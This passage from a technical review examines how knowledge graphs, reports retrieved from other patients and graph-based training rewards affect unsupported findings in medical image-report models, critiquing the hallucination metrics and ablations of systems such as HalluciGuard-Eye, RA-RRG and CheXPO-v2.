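Safari and colleagues describe the gate as a "hallucination check". In their example, the image has poor contrast and the image encoder predicts a normal scan, while the graph path leads to "infection" with high confidence. The gate moves to 0.25, which favours the graph, and they count this as suppressing a visual error. But PrimeKG contains nothing about this patient, and the system used the same poor image to choose which part of PrimeKG to search. The graph path's confidence is therefore not independent evidence of an infection. If the patient has no infection, the gate has helped to create an unsupported claim. Safari and colleagues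 don't report how often the gate moved in the right direction.

### Facts as a score for finished drafts

In HalluciGuard-Eye, the model writes five candidate responses, and the system then ranks them by

Score = log *P* + 0.3 × *s*<sub>align</sub> + 0.4 × *s*<sub>ground</sub>

*P* is the probability that the model assigned to the response. The alignment score *s*<sub>align</sub> estimates how well the response matches the image, on a scale from 0 to 1. To calculate the grounding score *s*<sub>ground</sub>, the system splits the response into claims, measures how similar each claim is to the closest retrieved graph entity, and averages the results.

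The weights limit how much the graph can change the ranking. If the grounding score ranges from 0 to 1, the graph can add at most 0.4 to a response's score. Since *e*<sup>0.4</sup> is about 1.5, a response with no grounding still ranks above a perfectly grounded one if their alignment scores are equal and the model considers it more than about 1.5 times as likely. If the grounded response also has the largest possible advantage in alignment, this threshold rises to about 2.

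A made-up example shows how an unsupported claim can be selected. Suppose the retina is healthy, and two of the candidates differ only in their statements about haemorrhages (bleeding).

| Candidate | log *P* | Alignment term | Grounding term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Scattered haemorrhages" | −40.0 | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | −39.52 |
| "No haemorrhages" | −40.4 | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | −39.77 |

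The alignment term favours the correct candidate, but not by enough. The grounding term makes no difference because both candidates mention something in the graph. The system also builds its graph query from the claims in the response. As in CliQ-RRG, the query therefore retrieves facts about any invented finding, and these make the response look well grounded.

### What Wu and colleagues built and tested

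HalluciGuard-Eye combines an image encoder with Vicuna-13B, an open language model. Wu and colleagues first trained it on eye images paired with text, using the graph as extra guidance. They then trained it to follow instructions, with an objective that rewarded high alignment, grounding and Hierarchical Factuality Scores. Finally, they used reinforcement learning based on 2,000 pairs of responses that ophthalmologists had annotated.

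The factuality score is a weighted sum of scores for anatomy (25%), disease descriptions (40%) and recommendations (35%). A separate image model checks the anatomy. The disease score compares the response with experts' lesion labels, using the graph to judge similarity. The recommendation score depends on whether a short path in the graph connects the diagnosis to the recommended action.

The tests used four public image collections. EyePACS (3,512 test images) and Messidor-2 (1,748) contain retinal photographs graded for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. OCTDL (310) and Kermany (1,000) contain optical coherence tomography scans, which show the retina in cross-section.

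Wu and colleagues compared HalluciGuard-Eye with eight other systems. Four are vision-language models without retrieval: LLaVA-Med, Med-Flamingo, HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen-VL-Chat. The other four are designed to retrieve evidence or detect hallucinations: Self-RAG, V-RAG, MedRAG and MediHallDetector. Wu and colleagues had trained HalluciGuard-Eye specifically on eye images, but they used the published versions of the other eight without further training on these collections.

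### Three reductions in the hallucination rate

On EyePACS, HalluciGuard-Eye's hallucination rate was 22.2%. How large a reduction this is depends on the comparison.

| Compared with | Its rate | Reduction in points | Relative reduction | Differences between the two systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | 38.4% | 16.2 | 42% | Model, training, retrieval and graph |
| MedRAG | 25.6% | 3.4 | 13% | Model, training and choice of graph |
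| HalluciGuard-Eye without its graph | 29.8% | 7.6 | 26% | The graph |

The 42% in the paper's abstract comes from the comparison with LLaVA-Med, which had the highest rate of the eight systems. LLaVA-Med is a general biomedical model from 2023, so the difference reflects specialised training on eye images as well as the graph.

MedRAG had the lowest rate of the eight. It has its own knowledge graph, originally for answering questions from patient records, so this comparison doesn't measure the value of having a graph. The 3.4-point difference is statistically clear (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 4.5), but it could come from the better graph, the image training or the choice between drafts.

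Only the ablation isolates the graph's effect. Removing the graph also left HalluciGuard-Eye with a higher rate than MedRAG, V-RAG (27.8%) or Self-RAG (29.4%), so by this measure its advantage over those systems depends on the graph. Other parts mattered too, since the rate rose to 28.9% without the instruction training and to 26.6% without the module that aligns text with the image.

The rate also depended on how much graph evidence the system retrieved. It was 24.8% when the system followed no edges beyond the first triples it retrieved, 22.2% with two steps, and 23.6% with four. Wu and colleagues attribute the higher rate at four steps to irrelevant paths. The share of critical evidence retrieved kept rising, from 72.4% with no steps to 89.8% with four. The best way of building the query gave a rate 2.7 points lower than a simple average of the entities in the response.

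On the other three collections, HalluciGuard-Eye's rates were between 23.8% and 25.7%. MedRAG's were 28.2% on Messidor-2 and 27.1% on Kermany.

### Why the hallucination rate favours the system

All of these figures depend on the rule that a claim counts as hallucinated only if its alignment score with the image is below 0.50 and it has no path in the graph with a grounding score of at least 0.60.

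An invented but plausible lesion can therefore pass on graph support alone, and a poor recommendation can pass because the sentence around it matches the image. If the two scores were accurate, 22.2% would be the minimum share of responses with an unsupported claim, and the true share could be much higher. Wu and colleagues don't report separate rates for claims without image support and claims without graph support, which would show how much higher.

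The rule also favours a system that uses the same graph. HalluciGuard-Eye is trained for high alignment and grounding, and then picks the draft that scores well on both. Claims are classed as hallucinated using the same two measures, so its hallucination rate could fall without its reports becoming more accurate. The eight other systems did not choose their outputs this way.

The ablation has the same weakness. Without the graph, the system can no longer choose drafts that are well grounded in it, so more of its claims would fail the graph test even if they matched the image equally well. This may account for an unknown part of the 7.6-point reduction. The factuality score, 81.7 for HalluciGuard-Eye and 76.2 for MedRAG, is not independent either, because the training objective included it.

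### Results that do not depend on the graph's own score

Several other results use labels or judgements from people, and the table gives the main ones. AUC is the same measure as the AUROC used in the MM-KG tests.

| Result | HalluciGuard-Eye | Comparison | Source of the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinopathy on EyePACS, sensitivity and specificity | 89.6%, 92.1% | MedRAG: 87.2%, 89.4% | Grades supplied with the images |
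| The same task, AUC | 0.951 | Without the graph: 0.917 | Grades supplied with the images |
| Presence of lesions in 1,500 reports, F1 | 90.8% | MedRAG: 84.1% | Ophthalmologists' lesion labels |
| Location of lesions in the same reports, accuracy | 89.2% | MedRAG: 81.0% | Ophthalmologists' lesion labels |
| Accuracy of 200 responses, scale of 1 to 5 | 4.26 | MedRAG: 3.72 | Five ophthalmologists |
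| Trustworthiness of the same responses | 3.92 | MedRAG: 3.28 | Five ophthalmologists |

Of these results, only the fall in AUC isolates the graph's effect. It suggests that the graph does more than help the text pass a graph-based test, but AUC measures how well the system detects disease, not how many unsupported claims it writes.

The lesion results come closer to measuring unsupported claims, because a reported lesion that is absent from the experts' labels lowers the F1 score. But missed lesions lower it too, and Wu and colleagues don't give precision separately. It is also unclear whether any of the 1,500 images were in the model's training data.

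Wu and colleagues did not test the model on these labels without the graph, but they did use lesion labels to test the module that aligns text with the image. For lesions covering less than 0.25% of the image, this module raised F1 from 69.8% to 84.7%, so at least some of the improvement in describing lesions comes from better image reading.

The five ophthalmologists rated 200 responses from each system they reviewed and judged whether each response contained unsupported clinical claims. Their agreement on these judgements was substantial (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The paper gives the average ratings but not the rate of unsupported claims for any system, which would have been the most useful number. It also does not state whether the ophthalmologists knew which system had written each response.

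### The cohort of 512 patients

Wu and colleagues also tested the system on past examinations of 512 patients (928 eyes) from one centre over four years. They fixed the model, the graph and all thresholds before the reference labels were final. About a third of the eyes had retinopathy serious enough for referral to a specialist.

HalluciGuard-Eye detected 88.9% of the referable cases with 90.7% specificity, compared with 85.0% and 88.1% for MedRAG. Human graders supplied the reference, so these results don't depend on the graph-based measure. Sensitivity fell from 91.7% on high-quality images to 84.1% on low-quality ones.

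Wu and colleagues also measured serious hallucinations in this cohort, defined as unsupported statements that could delay a referral or lead to unnecessary urgent treatment. HalluciGuard-Eye's responses contained at least one in 8.5% of cases, compared with 14.4% for MedRAG. This definition is more useful to a clinician than the general one because it covers invented sight-threatening disease and wrong referral advice. But it also covers missed disease, which is an omission, and Wu and colleagues don't report omissions separately. HalluciGuard-Eye missed fewer cases, which alone would lower its rate. They also don't explain who decided that a statement was unsupported, so this result may still depend on the graph-based rule.

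By the general definition, the two systems' rates in the cohort were 23.5% and 27.8%, close to those on the public collections.

### Ophthalmologists with and without the system

In another experiment, 24 ophthalmologists made referral decisions on 480 cases, with and without HalluciGuard-Eye's output. The researchers balanced the order of the two conditions so that practice would not favour either one.

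| | Unaided | With HalluciGuard-Eye |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 86.9% | 92.7% |
| Specificity | 88.2% | 91.0% |
| Serious decision errors | 11.5% | 6.9% |
| Median reading time | 52 seconds | 42 seconds |

These are decisions by doctors, so the scoring rule for hallucinations can't have affected them. They suggest that the system is useful for deciding on referrals despite the unsupported claims in its responses. But the doctors had no other AI system or version without the graph to compare it with, so an ordinary retinopathy classifier might have helped them just as much. The experiment also doesn't show whether the doctors noticed unsupported claims or followed the graph paths that are meant to justify the output. Faster reading could mean that the output was clear or that the doctors checked it less.

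### What other ablations attribute to the graph

R2GenKG and GraphRAG-Rad also write reports from images, and KG-CMI answers questions about images. All three convert their graphs into vectors, and each has an ablation that removes the graph or its encoder.

| System | Graph | Without the graph | With the graph | Were unsupported claims measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2GenKG | M3KG, extracted from chest radiograph reports | Precision 0.315 | Precision 0.346 | Only through the precision of disease labels |
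| GraphRAG-Rad | PrimeKG | BLEU-4 0.535 | BLEU-4 0.625 | No |
| KG-CMI | Organs and diseases, supplied with the SLAKE question set | Accuracy 83.72% | Accuracy 84.26% | No |

Wang, Qiao and colleagues gave R2GenKG about 300 of M3KG's most frequently connected entities. A network turns these entities into vectors that reflect their relations. Attention layers then let the image and the graph influence each other, and the language model Llama2 receives the combined result. Every image starts with the same set of entities, and the system doesn't record which triples influenced a sentence. Because M3KG isn't curated, the results don't show what a curated graph would contribute.

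Adding only the graph encoder raised precision by 0.031 and recall from 0.224 to 0.273, so the model reported more of the true findings without a proportional increase in false ones. This is modest evidence of a benefit, but about two-thirds of the positive findings it reported still did not match the reference. The complete system, with two more components, had slightly lower precision (0.338) than the version with only the graph encoder. More graph content did not reliably help either. With 400 entities, BLEU-4 was 0.100, compared with 0.101 for the model without a graph.

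GraphRAG-Rad is more relevant to curated graphs, and its gain looks larger. When the researchers replaced the retrieved part of PrimeKG with a random part, BLEU-4 fell to 0.512, below the score without any graph. So the choice of facts mattered, as it did in MM-KG and PathKGen. But the ablation used only BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L, which compare wording. The test set had only 109 images, from a collection in which nearly half show COVID-19. Retrieving terms such as "ground-glass opacity" and "viral pneumonia" could bring the wording closer to the reference reports without making the findings more accurate.

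The paths can also mislead. In one example, the path goes from ground-glass opacity (a hazy area in the lung) to viral pneumonia and then to COVID-19. Many conditions cause ground-glass opacity, so the finding doesn't establish the diagnosis, although Safari and colleagues present the path as clinical deduction. They acknowledge that they have no quantitative test of whether the paths are correct.

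In *KG-CMI*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a system that picks its answer from a fixed list. The system uses a graph connecting diseases to organs to decide which words of the question to emphasise. According to the paper's formula, this step outputs weighted averages of the question's word vectors, so the graph affects the weights but does not pass its facts on directly.

Removing the graph module lowered accuracy by 0.54 points on SLAKE, 0.79 on VQA-RAD and 0.73 on OVQA, a set of orthopaedic questions. VQA-RAD has 451 test questions, so the drop there amounts to fewer than four answers. But adding the same module to a basic version of the system raised VQA-RAD accuracy by 5.86 points, so most of what the graph added there must overlap with what the other components provide. Accuracy scores also don't show whether the model invented an abnormality or missed one, because every wrong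 answer counts equally.

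## When other patients' reports serve as evidence

Most systems that retrieve material for a radiology model look for earlier examinations that resemble the new one and give the model the radiologists' reports on them, rather than searching a graph.

A system that retrieves reports from similar patients is fairly easy to build, because a hospital with an archive already has the images and reports. It can help because patients whose radiographs look alike sometimes have the same disease. But a retrieved report supports a claim differently from a graph fact. The triple "heart failure – may cause – pleural effusion" holds for patients in general, so a model that repeats it is at least making a true statement. A retrieved sentence such as "there is a small left pleural effusion" describes another patient on a particular day, and is true of the new patient only if that patient also has one.

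### One hundred radiographs under three conditions

*When Retrieval Hurts* measured how often a model carries findings over from one patient to another. It used 500 MIMIC-CXR studies, 400 to retrieve from and 100 to test on, with no patient in both groups. For each test case, BiomedCLIP picked the three most similar images from the 400. LLaVA-1.5, a general vision-language model, then wrote one report from the test image alone, one with the reports for those three images added, and one with three mismatched reports, which shared no disease labels with the patient.

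CheXbert labelled all the texts. The researchers called a finding unsupported if the generated report contained it and the reference report did not. They called an unsupported finding retrieval-induced if it also appeared in a retrieved report.

| | Image only | With similar patients' reports | With mismatched reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical F1 (CheXbert) | 0.201 | 0.402 | 0.043 |
| Reports with an unsupported finding | 32% | 80% | 98% |
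| Reports with a retrieval-induced finding | 0% | 76% | 98% |
| Omission rate | 80% | 74% | 78% |

An unsupported finding can also appear in a retrieved report by coincidence, especially when three are retrieved. To estimate how often this happens, the researchers took the reports the model wrote from the image alone and compared them with the reports that retrieval would have supplied. In 18% of the image-only reports, an unsupported finding also appeared in the reports the model had never seen. The researchers therefore attribute the other 58 percentage points of the 76% to retrieval.

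This control probably underestimates how often findings overlap by chance. Only 32% of the image-only reports had any unsupported finding, and more than half of those (18 of 32) overlapped by chance. At the same rate, a model with unsupported findings in 80% of its reports would overlap by chance in about 45% of all its reports, which would reduce the overlap beyond chance from 58 points to about 31. But the model and the images were the same in all three conditions, so the rise from 32% to 80% must come from the added reports.

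The wording is more direct evidence of copying. With similar patients' reports in the prompt, 95% of the generated reports contained a run of at least eight words that occurred in a retrieved report but not in the reference. The longest such run in each report had a median length of 17 words, and the longest overall was 70. None of the reports generated from the image alone contained such a run. The copied passages described a catheter's position, a large thyroid goitre "as seen on prior CT", and an absent right breast. CheXbert has no label for a goitre or a missing breast, so the 80% doesn't include reports whose only unsupported claims were about such findings.

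### How F1 doubled while unsupported findings multiplied

F1 could rise a lot because LLaVA-1.5 identified very few true findings on its own. In 55 of the 100 studies, it identified at least one true finding with similar patients' reports that it had missed without them. The omission rate barely fell, presumably because it counts every report that misses at least one finding.

The gain in F1 can hide the harm. In a made-up example that matches the two F1 scores, the test patients have 100 findings in total.

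| | True findings reported | False findings reported | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 15 | 35 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| With retrieved reports | 50 | 100 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Here F1 doubles and precision rises slightly, but the model reports three times as many findings, so the number of false ones almost triples. A doctor would have to catch 100 false findings instead of 35, and neither F1 nor precision reflects that increase.

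### Why normal radiographs brought back disease

The encoder responds more to anatomy than to disease, so a healthy person's closest match may be a sick person of similar build. As a result, retrieval returned at least one abnormal case for 24 of the 28 normal radiographs. It worked better for patients with disease, finding a report with at least one matching label for 55 of 72.

The share of normal studies in the store also affects the results. If it were 28%, as in the test set, three reports picked at random would all be normal only about 2% of the time, or for fewer than one of the 28 patients. BiomedCLIP retrieved three normal reports for four of them, which is somewhat better than chance. Even with the same encoder, a store with more normal studies would probably reduce the number of healthy patients who get abnormal reports. The researchers recommend treating the balance of normal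 studies as a safety matter, particularly for hospitals with only a few hundred earlier reports.

### Filtering by similarity and by disease

In this experiment, using a retrieved report only when its image was very similar to the new one would not have been an effective safeguard against unsupported findings. The average similarity of the best match was 0.944 when retrieval induced an unsupported finding and 0.941 when it didn't. Across quarters of cases ordered from least to most similar, the share with a retrieval-induced finding was 80%, 80%, 60% and 84%. Nearly every stored image looked similar to nearly every new one, with best-match scores from 0.860 to 0.979, so no cut-off separated good matches from bad ones.

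The researchers then simulated a filter based on disease labels. It measures agreement as the number of labels that the patient and the retrieved report share, divided by the number that either has. The researchers counted the unsupported findings that remained in the retrieved reports and measured what share of the patient's true findings those reports still covered.

| Filter | Reports kept per patient | Unsupported findings available | True findings covered |
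|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00 | 2.18 | 60% |
| Only the most similar image | 1.00 | 0.99 | 33% |
| Label agreement of at least 0.2 | 1.42 | 0.84 | 60% |
| Label agreement of at least 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.35 | 47% |
| No label that the patient lacks | 1.28 | 0.00 | 27% |

The filter at 0.2 removed 61% of the unsupported findings without losing any coverage, but it used the patient's true labels, which a working system would not have. Some of the result also follows from the definitions, because filtering for agreement with the true labels is bound to reduce disagreement with them, and dropping a report that shares no findings with the patient can't reduce coverage.

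When the researchers replaced the true labels with those in the model's own image-only report, coverage fell to 16%, because that report missed so much. They conclude that the filter needs a dedicated chest X-ray classifier. The classifier's mistakes would then affect which reports the filter keeps. For example, if the classifier labeled a healthy lung as having pneumonia, the filter would keep the reports that mention pneumonia.

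### A small pilot, and a larger test in the same direction

The study is a pilot with 100 test cases and a small store. A larger store would probably contain better matches. LLaVA-1.5 is a general model from 2023 with no special training in radiology. A model that reads radiographs well might rely less on the retrieved text, so the 80% is not an estimate for current systems. The simulated filters selected reports without generating new ones, so their effect on the finished text is unknown.

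*Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* describes a larger test using a model trained for the task and 3,858 MIMIC-CXR images. One component of its system, RG-MVR, retrieves reports and weakens any content that the image supports poorly. Adding only this component raised recall from 0.490 to 0.547 and F1 from 0.460 to 0.477, but it also raised the hallucination rate, measured with disease labels, from 41.5% to 46.0%. The rate also rose in the pilot, by much more.

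The hallucination rate fell to 39.1% with two more components, one that weighs the image against the retrieved text and one that predicts diagnoses. Recall was 0.518, still above the starting point. So retrieval doesn't have to increase unsupported findings overall if other parts of the system compensate.

Two physicians also compared reports from the basic model and the full system on 22 examinations from another hospital. Unsupported comparisons with earlier scans appeared in 20 of the basic model's reports and 9 of the full system's. Unsupported statements about devices or procedures appeared in 15 of the basic model's reports and 7 of the full system's. But 20 of the full system's reports still contained something wrong or unsupported, as did all 22 of the basic model's. When the researchers gave the system the correct diagnoses for these patients, its hallucination rate fell from 88%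 to 26%, so most of the hallucinations at the new hospital seem to have come from misreading the images.

### When the text contradicts the image

Models copy false findings from retrieved reports even though they could check those findings against the image. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, tested this weakness by making the text and image conflict. They used 1,000 MIMIC-CXR cases, half of them normal and half with exactly one of five conditions, and asked eight models whether each case was abnormal. In one test, they replaced the patient's text with that of a patient with the opposite diagnosis. In another, they kept the text and replaced the image.

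| Model | Matching image and text | Text replaced | Image replaced | Text only | Image only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.50 |

All the figures are accuracies against the original patient's diagnosis, and guessing would score 0.50. A high score in the third column of figures is therefore bad, because it means the model kept its answer after the image was swapped for one with the opposite diagnosis. The two strongest models followed the text about as closely as the weakest. Medical training did not prevent this, as MedGemma 1.5 fell from 0.79 to 0.26 when the text changed.

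The accuracies imply that at least 78% of GPT-5's correct answers became wrong when the text was replaced. The paper reports 62%, which is too low to be consistent with those accuracies, but both figures are very high.

Favoring the text is somewhat reasonable here, because GPT-5 was right 83% of the time from the text alone and 67% from the image alone. The prompt also presented the text as the patient's own, whereas a retrieval system can label its reports as other people's, so the experiment is closer to a mix-up of records than to ordinary retrieval. But it shows that a model can't be relied on to detect when a text belongs to the wrong patient. An instruction to prioritize the image made no meaningful difference.

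The strongest models did much better when the extra text was irrelevant and the correct text was still present. Restrepo and colleagues added up to five invented earlier reports of scans such as a brain MRI, a knee X-ray and a contradictory chest X-ray. With all five, GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 0.86 to 0.84 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.86 to 0.85, while LLaVA-1.5's fell from 0.79 to 0.66. Clear dates and body parts may have helped, and having the correct report to copy from may have helped too.

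### Which way the misleading text pulls

In *MC-CXR*, Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 240 radiographs. Each model had to choose one of twelve labels for each image. They first recorded which cases a model got right from the image alone, then added misleading context that a radiologist had written or selected to suggest a specific wrong label. The table gives averages across the ten models.

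| Misleading context | Correct answers that became wrong | Of these, answers that matched the suggested label |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical reason for the scan | 45.6% | 64.2% |
| Report on an earlier scan | 60.9% | 64.7% |
| Preliminary note on the current scan | 78.1% | 85.3% |
| Another patient's radiograph as the earlier scan | 35.7% | 18.0% |
| Arrow pointing to the wrong place | 61.7% | 16.5% |

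The last column shows that misleading images and arrows changed the models' answers in no consistent direction, while misleading text moved them towards the particular finding it described. A finding could pass from a retrieved report into a new one in the same way.

The first column needs more caution because even accurate context changed 28.8% of the correct answers on average, so part of the effect is instability. The models also answered only 8% to 36% of cases correctly from the image alone, so each model's rates rest on just 20 to 86 cases, some of which were probably lucky guesses. In a small trial, a prompt that drew attention to possible conflicts reduced GPT-5.5's errors with misleading text, unlike the image-priority instruction that Restrepo and colleagues tried. Newer models have replaced those in both studies.

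Training can also reduce a model's over-reliance on retrieved text. Two systems collected cases in which relying on retrieved text had led a model to a wrong answer, then used them to train the model to prefer better answers. In *RULE* (2024), this reduced the error rate by 42.9% and over-reliance on retrieved text by 47.3% on average. In *MMed-RAG* (2024), the share of errors caused by interference from retrieved text fell from 43.3% to 8.4%. One result in *RULE* is a caution for reports, because training on image descriptions instead of questions merely moved the model's answers away from the retrieved text.

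### Choosing reports that state the same facts

Other researchers have tried to improve what the system retrieves. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Aware Multimodal Retrieval Augmentation for Accurate Medical Radiology Report Generation*, built FactMM-RAG, an early attempt to match reports by content instead of appearance. They used RadGraph to turn each training report into a list of entities and relations, and scored the similarity of two reports as

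similarity = 2 × shared items / (items in report 1 + items in report 2)

If two reports with 10 and 14 items share 6, their similarity is 12/24, or 0.5. Pairs above a threshold counted as factual matches. Sun and colleagues then trained an encoder to place each image close to the reports that factually matched its own report. For a new patient, the system has only the image, so it can't compare facts between reports and relies on what the encoder learned.

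On MIMIC-CXR, F1 for five common CheXbert labels was 0.496 without retrieval, 0.537 with the best of six other retrieval programs, and 0.602 with FactMM-RAG. One of the six, GLoRIA, scored 0.476, which is lower than the score without retrieval. RadGraph F1 rose from 0.234 to 0.257, though FactMM-RAG's use of RadGraph in training may have contributed. Sun and colleagues don't report precision, so it is unclear whether false findings fell.

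Another of their results suggests that the vision-language model contributed little to the diagnoses. When they skipped the model and used the retrieved report from another patient unchanged, F1 was 0.605, about the same as the 0.602 for the newly written report. When they used the reference report to choose the best match from the 125,417 training reports, F1 reached 0.972. So the store nearly always contained a report with the right five labels, and the difficulty was finding it from the image.

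### Showing the model the similar images too

Visual RAG, the system that Chu and colleagues tested with entity probing, gives the model similar images as well as their reports. This is meant to let the model compare the images and ignore a report whose image differs in the relevant place. Chu and colleagues found only a small advantage. On MIMIC-CXR, RadFM's F1 was 0.711 with the retrieved reports alone, 0.705 with the images alone and 0.721 with both. Its precision was 0.921 without retrieval, 0.760 with the reports and 0.770 with both, so adding the images recovered little of the precision lost to retrieval.

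Training the model to work with several images helped a little more, raising F1 to 0.751 and precision to 0.790. The same training worked better for a version of LLaVA already adapted to chest radiographs. Its recall rose from 0.475 without retrieval to 0.944 with it, while precision fell from 0.953 to 0.897. If these figures pool all the questions, false "yes" answers rose from about 2 to about 11 for every 100 findings present. This trade-off is better than the untrained RadFM's, but it still means more unsupported claims.

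Chu and colleagues also used the answers to correct finished reports. They collected every disease named in the report or in similar patients' reports, asked the model about each one, and had a text model rewrite the report to fit the answers. RadGraph F1 rose from 0.163 to 0.194. The procedure can delete an invented finding, but it can also add a false one from a similar patient's report if the model wrongly answers "yes". Chu and colleagues don't report how often each happened.

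### Retrieving phrases instead of whole reports

A whole report from another patient mixes findings that fit the new patient with others that don't, so *RA-RRG* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) retrieves short phrases instead. It uses RadGraph and a language model to break the training reports into 243,064 distinct phrases, leaving out comparisons with earlier scans. A vision program predicts which phrases fit the image, and GPT-4o writes the report from those phrases alone, without the image.

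The system almost eliminated one kind of unsupported claim. The word "unchanged", which makes no sense without an earlier scan, appeared in 73.5% of reports from a version that retrieved whole sentences and 0.03% of reports from the version that retrieved phrases. The word became rare because comparisons had been removed from the store, leaving the system hardly any to copy.

Using phrases instead of sentences did little to reduce false findings. Precision on CheXbert labels was 0.492 with sentences and 0.491 with phrases, while recall rose from 0.557 to 0.599. On RadGraph, a stricter comparison, entity precision rose slightly, from 0.311 to 0.334. Overall, RA-RRG had a CheXbert F1 of 0.585 and a RadGraph F1 of 0.267, which matched or exceeded the scores of the larger models that Park and colleagues compared it with.

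The retrieved phrases had a precision of 0.517 before GPT-4o wrote the report, and the finished report had 0.519, so nearly all the retrieval errors passed into the text. This was expected, because GPT-4o couldn't see the image and had no way to tell which phrases were wrong. No radiologist assessed the reports.

### Retrieving by anatomical region

The system in *AR-RRG* first looks for eight kinds of abnormality and marks where each one is. It then retrieves the three closest descriptions for each marked region. It also retrieves one whole report whose labels match the detected findings and uses it as a template. This label matching is close to the filter that *When Retrieval Hurts* recommends, but it uses a detector's findings instead of the true labels.

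If more than six of the ten most similar patients have a finding that the detector missed, the system also adds it to the new patient's list. The ablation on MIMIC-CXR added the system's parts one at a time.

| Version | CheXbert F1, 14 labels | RadGraph F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Detector only | 0.543 | 0.139 |
| With the template report | 0.548 | 0.145 |
| With descriptions of each region | 0.526 | 0.221 |
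| With the vote among similar patients | 0.582 | 0.226 |
| With direct access to the image and further training | 0.630 | 0.352 |

Retrieving descriptions by region made the reports match the references more closely in detail but made the disease labels less accurate. The researchers suggest that the retrieved text introduced a stylistic bias. The largest gain in RadGraph F1 came in the last step, which gave the language model the image as input and trained it for the task. The ablation doesn't test these two changes separately.

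The vote improved F1 by adding 1,087 true findings, but it also added 625 false ones. About 64% of the additions were correct overall, with 69% correct for pleural effusion and only 25% for consolidation. The pilot had the same trade-off on a smaller scale, though here a larger share of the additions was correct. Even the true additions are a problem for traceability, because the system reports them on the basis that other patients had them. A reader who asked for the evidence would get a list of similar cases instead of a location in the image.

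### Which failures could affect graph facts

None of these experiments gave a model facts from a general medical graph, so what they mean for graphs is a matter of inference.

A general graph should not lead a model to copy another patient's details, because a triple about heart failure contains no catheter position, surgical history or comparison with an earlier scan. Graphs that store individual cases, such as those in MKG-CARE, don't have this protection.

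Models probably favour text over the image here too, since looking up the wrong tumour type nearly halved PathKGen's score. But the effect may be weaker for a single triple, because a triple only links a disease to a finding in general, whereas the misleading text in MC-CXR described a finding in the patient. A model might ignore the triple, or it might treat the triple's presence in the prompt as a hint that the patient has the disease.

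Normal images could be even harder to handle with a graph than with an archive of reports. An archive contains some normal reports, so a good search can return one. A medical graph consists mostly of diseases, findings and treatments, so almost any triple it returns for a healthy patient will be about something that patient doesn't have. The system would need an option to retrieve nothing, and it would have to read the image correctly to decide when to use it.

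Similarity scores are probably just as poor a filter when a system searches a graph with an image vector. A system that links named findings to nodes avoids this problem, but not the vision model's errors.

A general graph also lacks the main benefit of similar cases. Retrieved reports raised recall because they often contained a finding that the new patient had and the model had missed. A general graph can't supply such a finding, though it can prompt the model to look for one. Graph facts may therefore raise F1 less than similar reports do, but also lead to fewer invented findings. A direct test would give the same model the same normal images with either a triple about a disease or a sentence about that disease from another patient's report. Comparing how often the model reported the disease in each case would show how much safer the triple is.

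## Training a model with rewards drawn from a graph

Developers can also use a graph to train a model, rather than to supply facts as it writes. A program scores the model's text using triples from the graph, and training makes high-scoring text more likely. The finished model may not need the graph, in which case it can't retrieve the wrong fact about a new patient.

The method is reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer, a program gives the answer a number called the reward, and the training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that well-rewarded answers become more likely. A common version is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to each question, and the program compares each answer's reward with the average for the group:

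advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. A penalty keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself. Because advantages depend only on reward differences within the group, training does little to discourage an invented finding that appears in every answer.

### How CheXPO-v2 scores reasoning

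Liang, An and colleagues (2025), in *CheXPO-v2*, trained the vision-language model Phi-4-multimodal to answer questions about chest radiographs. The model writes out its reasoning and then gives a short answer. The public question sets they used contain no reasoning, so GPT-4o wrote some for each question from the correct answer and the radiologist's report. The model first learned to imitate these texts. GRPO came next, with eight answers per question and a reward that a program calculates in three steps:

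1. It extracts the medical entities in the model's reasoning and joins them into triples with the same three relations as RadGraph.
2. It does the same for GPT-4o's reasoning, which serves as the reference.
3. It divides the number of items that the two texts share by the number of distinct items in both texts together, once for entities and once for triples.

The total reward is

*R* = answer + 0.5 × entity overlap + 0.5 × triple overlap

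where "answer" is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

In a made-up example, the reference reasoning is "blunting of the costophrenic angle suggests an effusion" (the costophrenic angle is the corner where the diaphragm meets the ribs). This reasoning contains three entities and two triples, "blunting – located at – costophrenic angle" and "blunting – suggestive of – effusion". The table shows the reward for three versions of the model's reasoning, all of which reach the correct final answer.

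| Model's reasoning | Entity overlap | Triple overlap | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 3/3 | 2/2 | 2.00 |
| Adds an invented opacity in the lung | 3/5 | 2/3 | 1.63 |
| Mentions the blunting but not the effusion | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1.58 |

The reward falls by about the same amount whether the model invents a finding or omits one. A correct answer with completely unmatched reasoning would still score 1, the same as a wrong answer with perfect reasoning.

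Liang and colleagues' "knowledge graph reward" uses triples that describe one patient at a time, like RadGraph's, and that come from text GPT-4o wrote. The system has no store of medical knowledge, so the results don't show what a curated graph would contribute.

### What the triples added to training on answers alone

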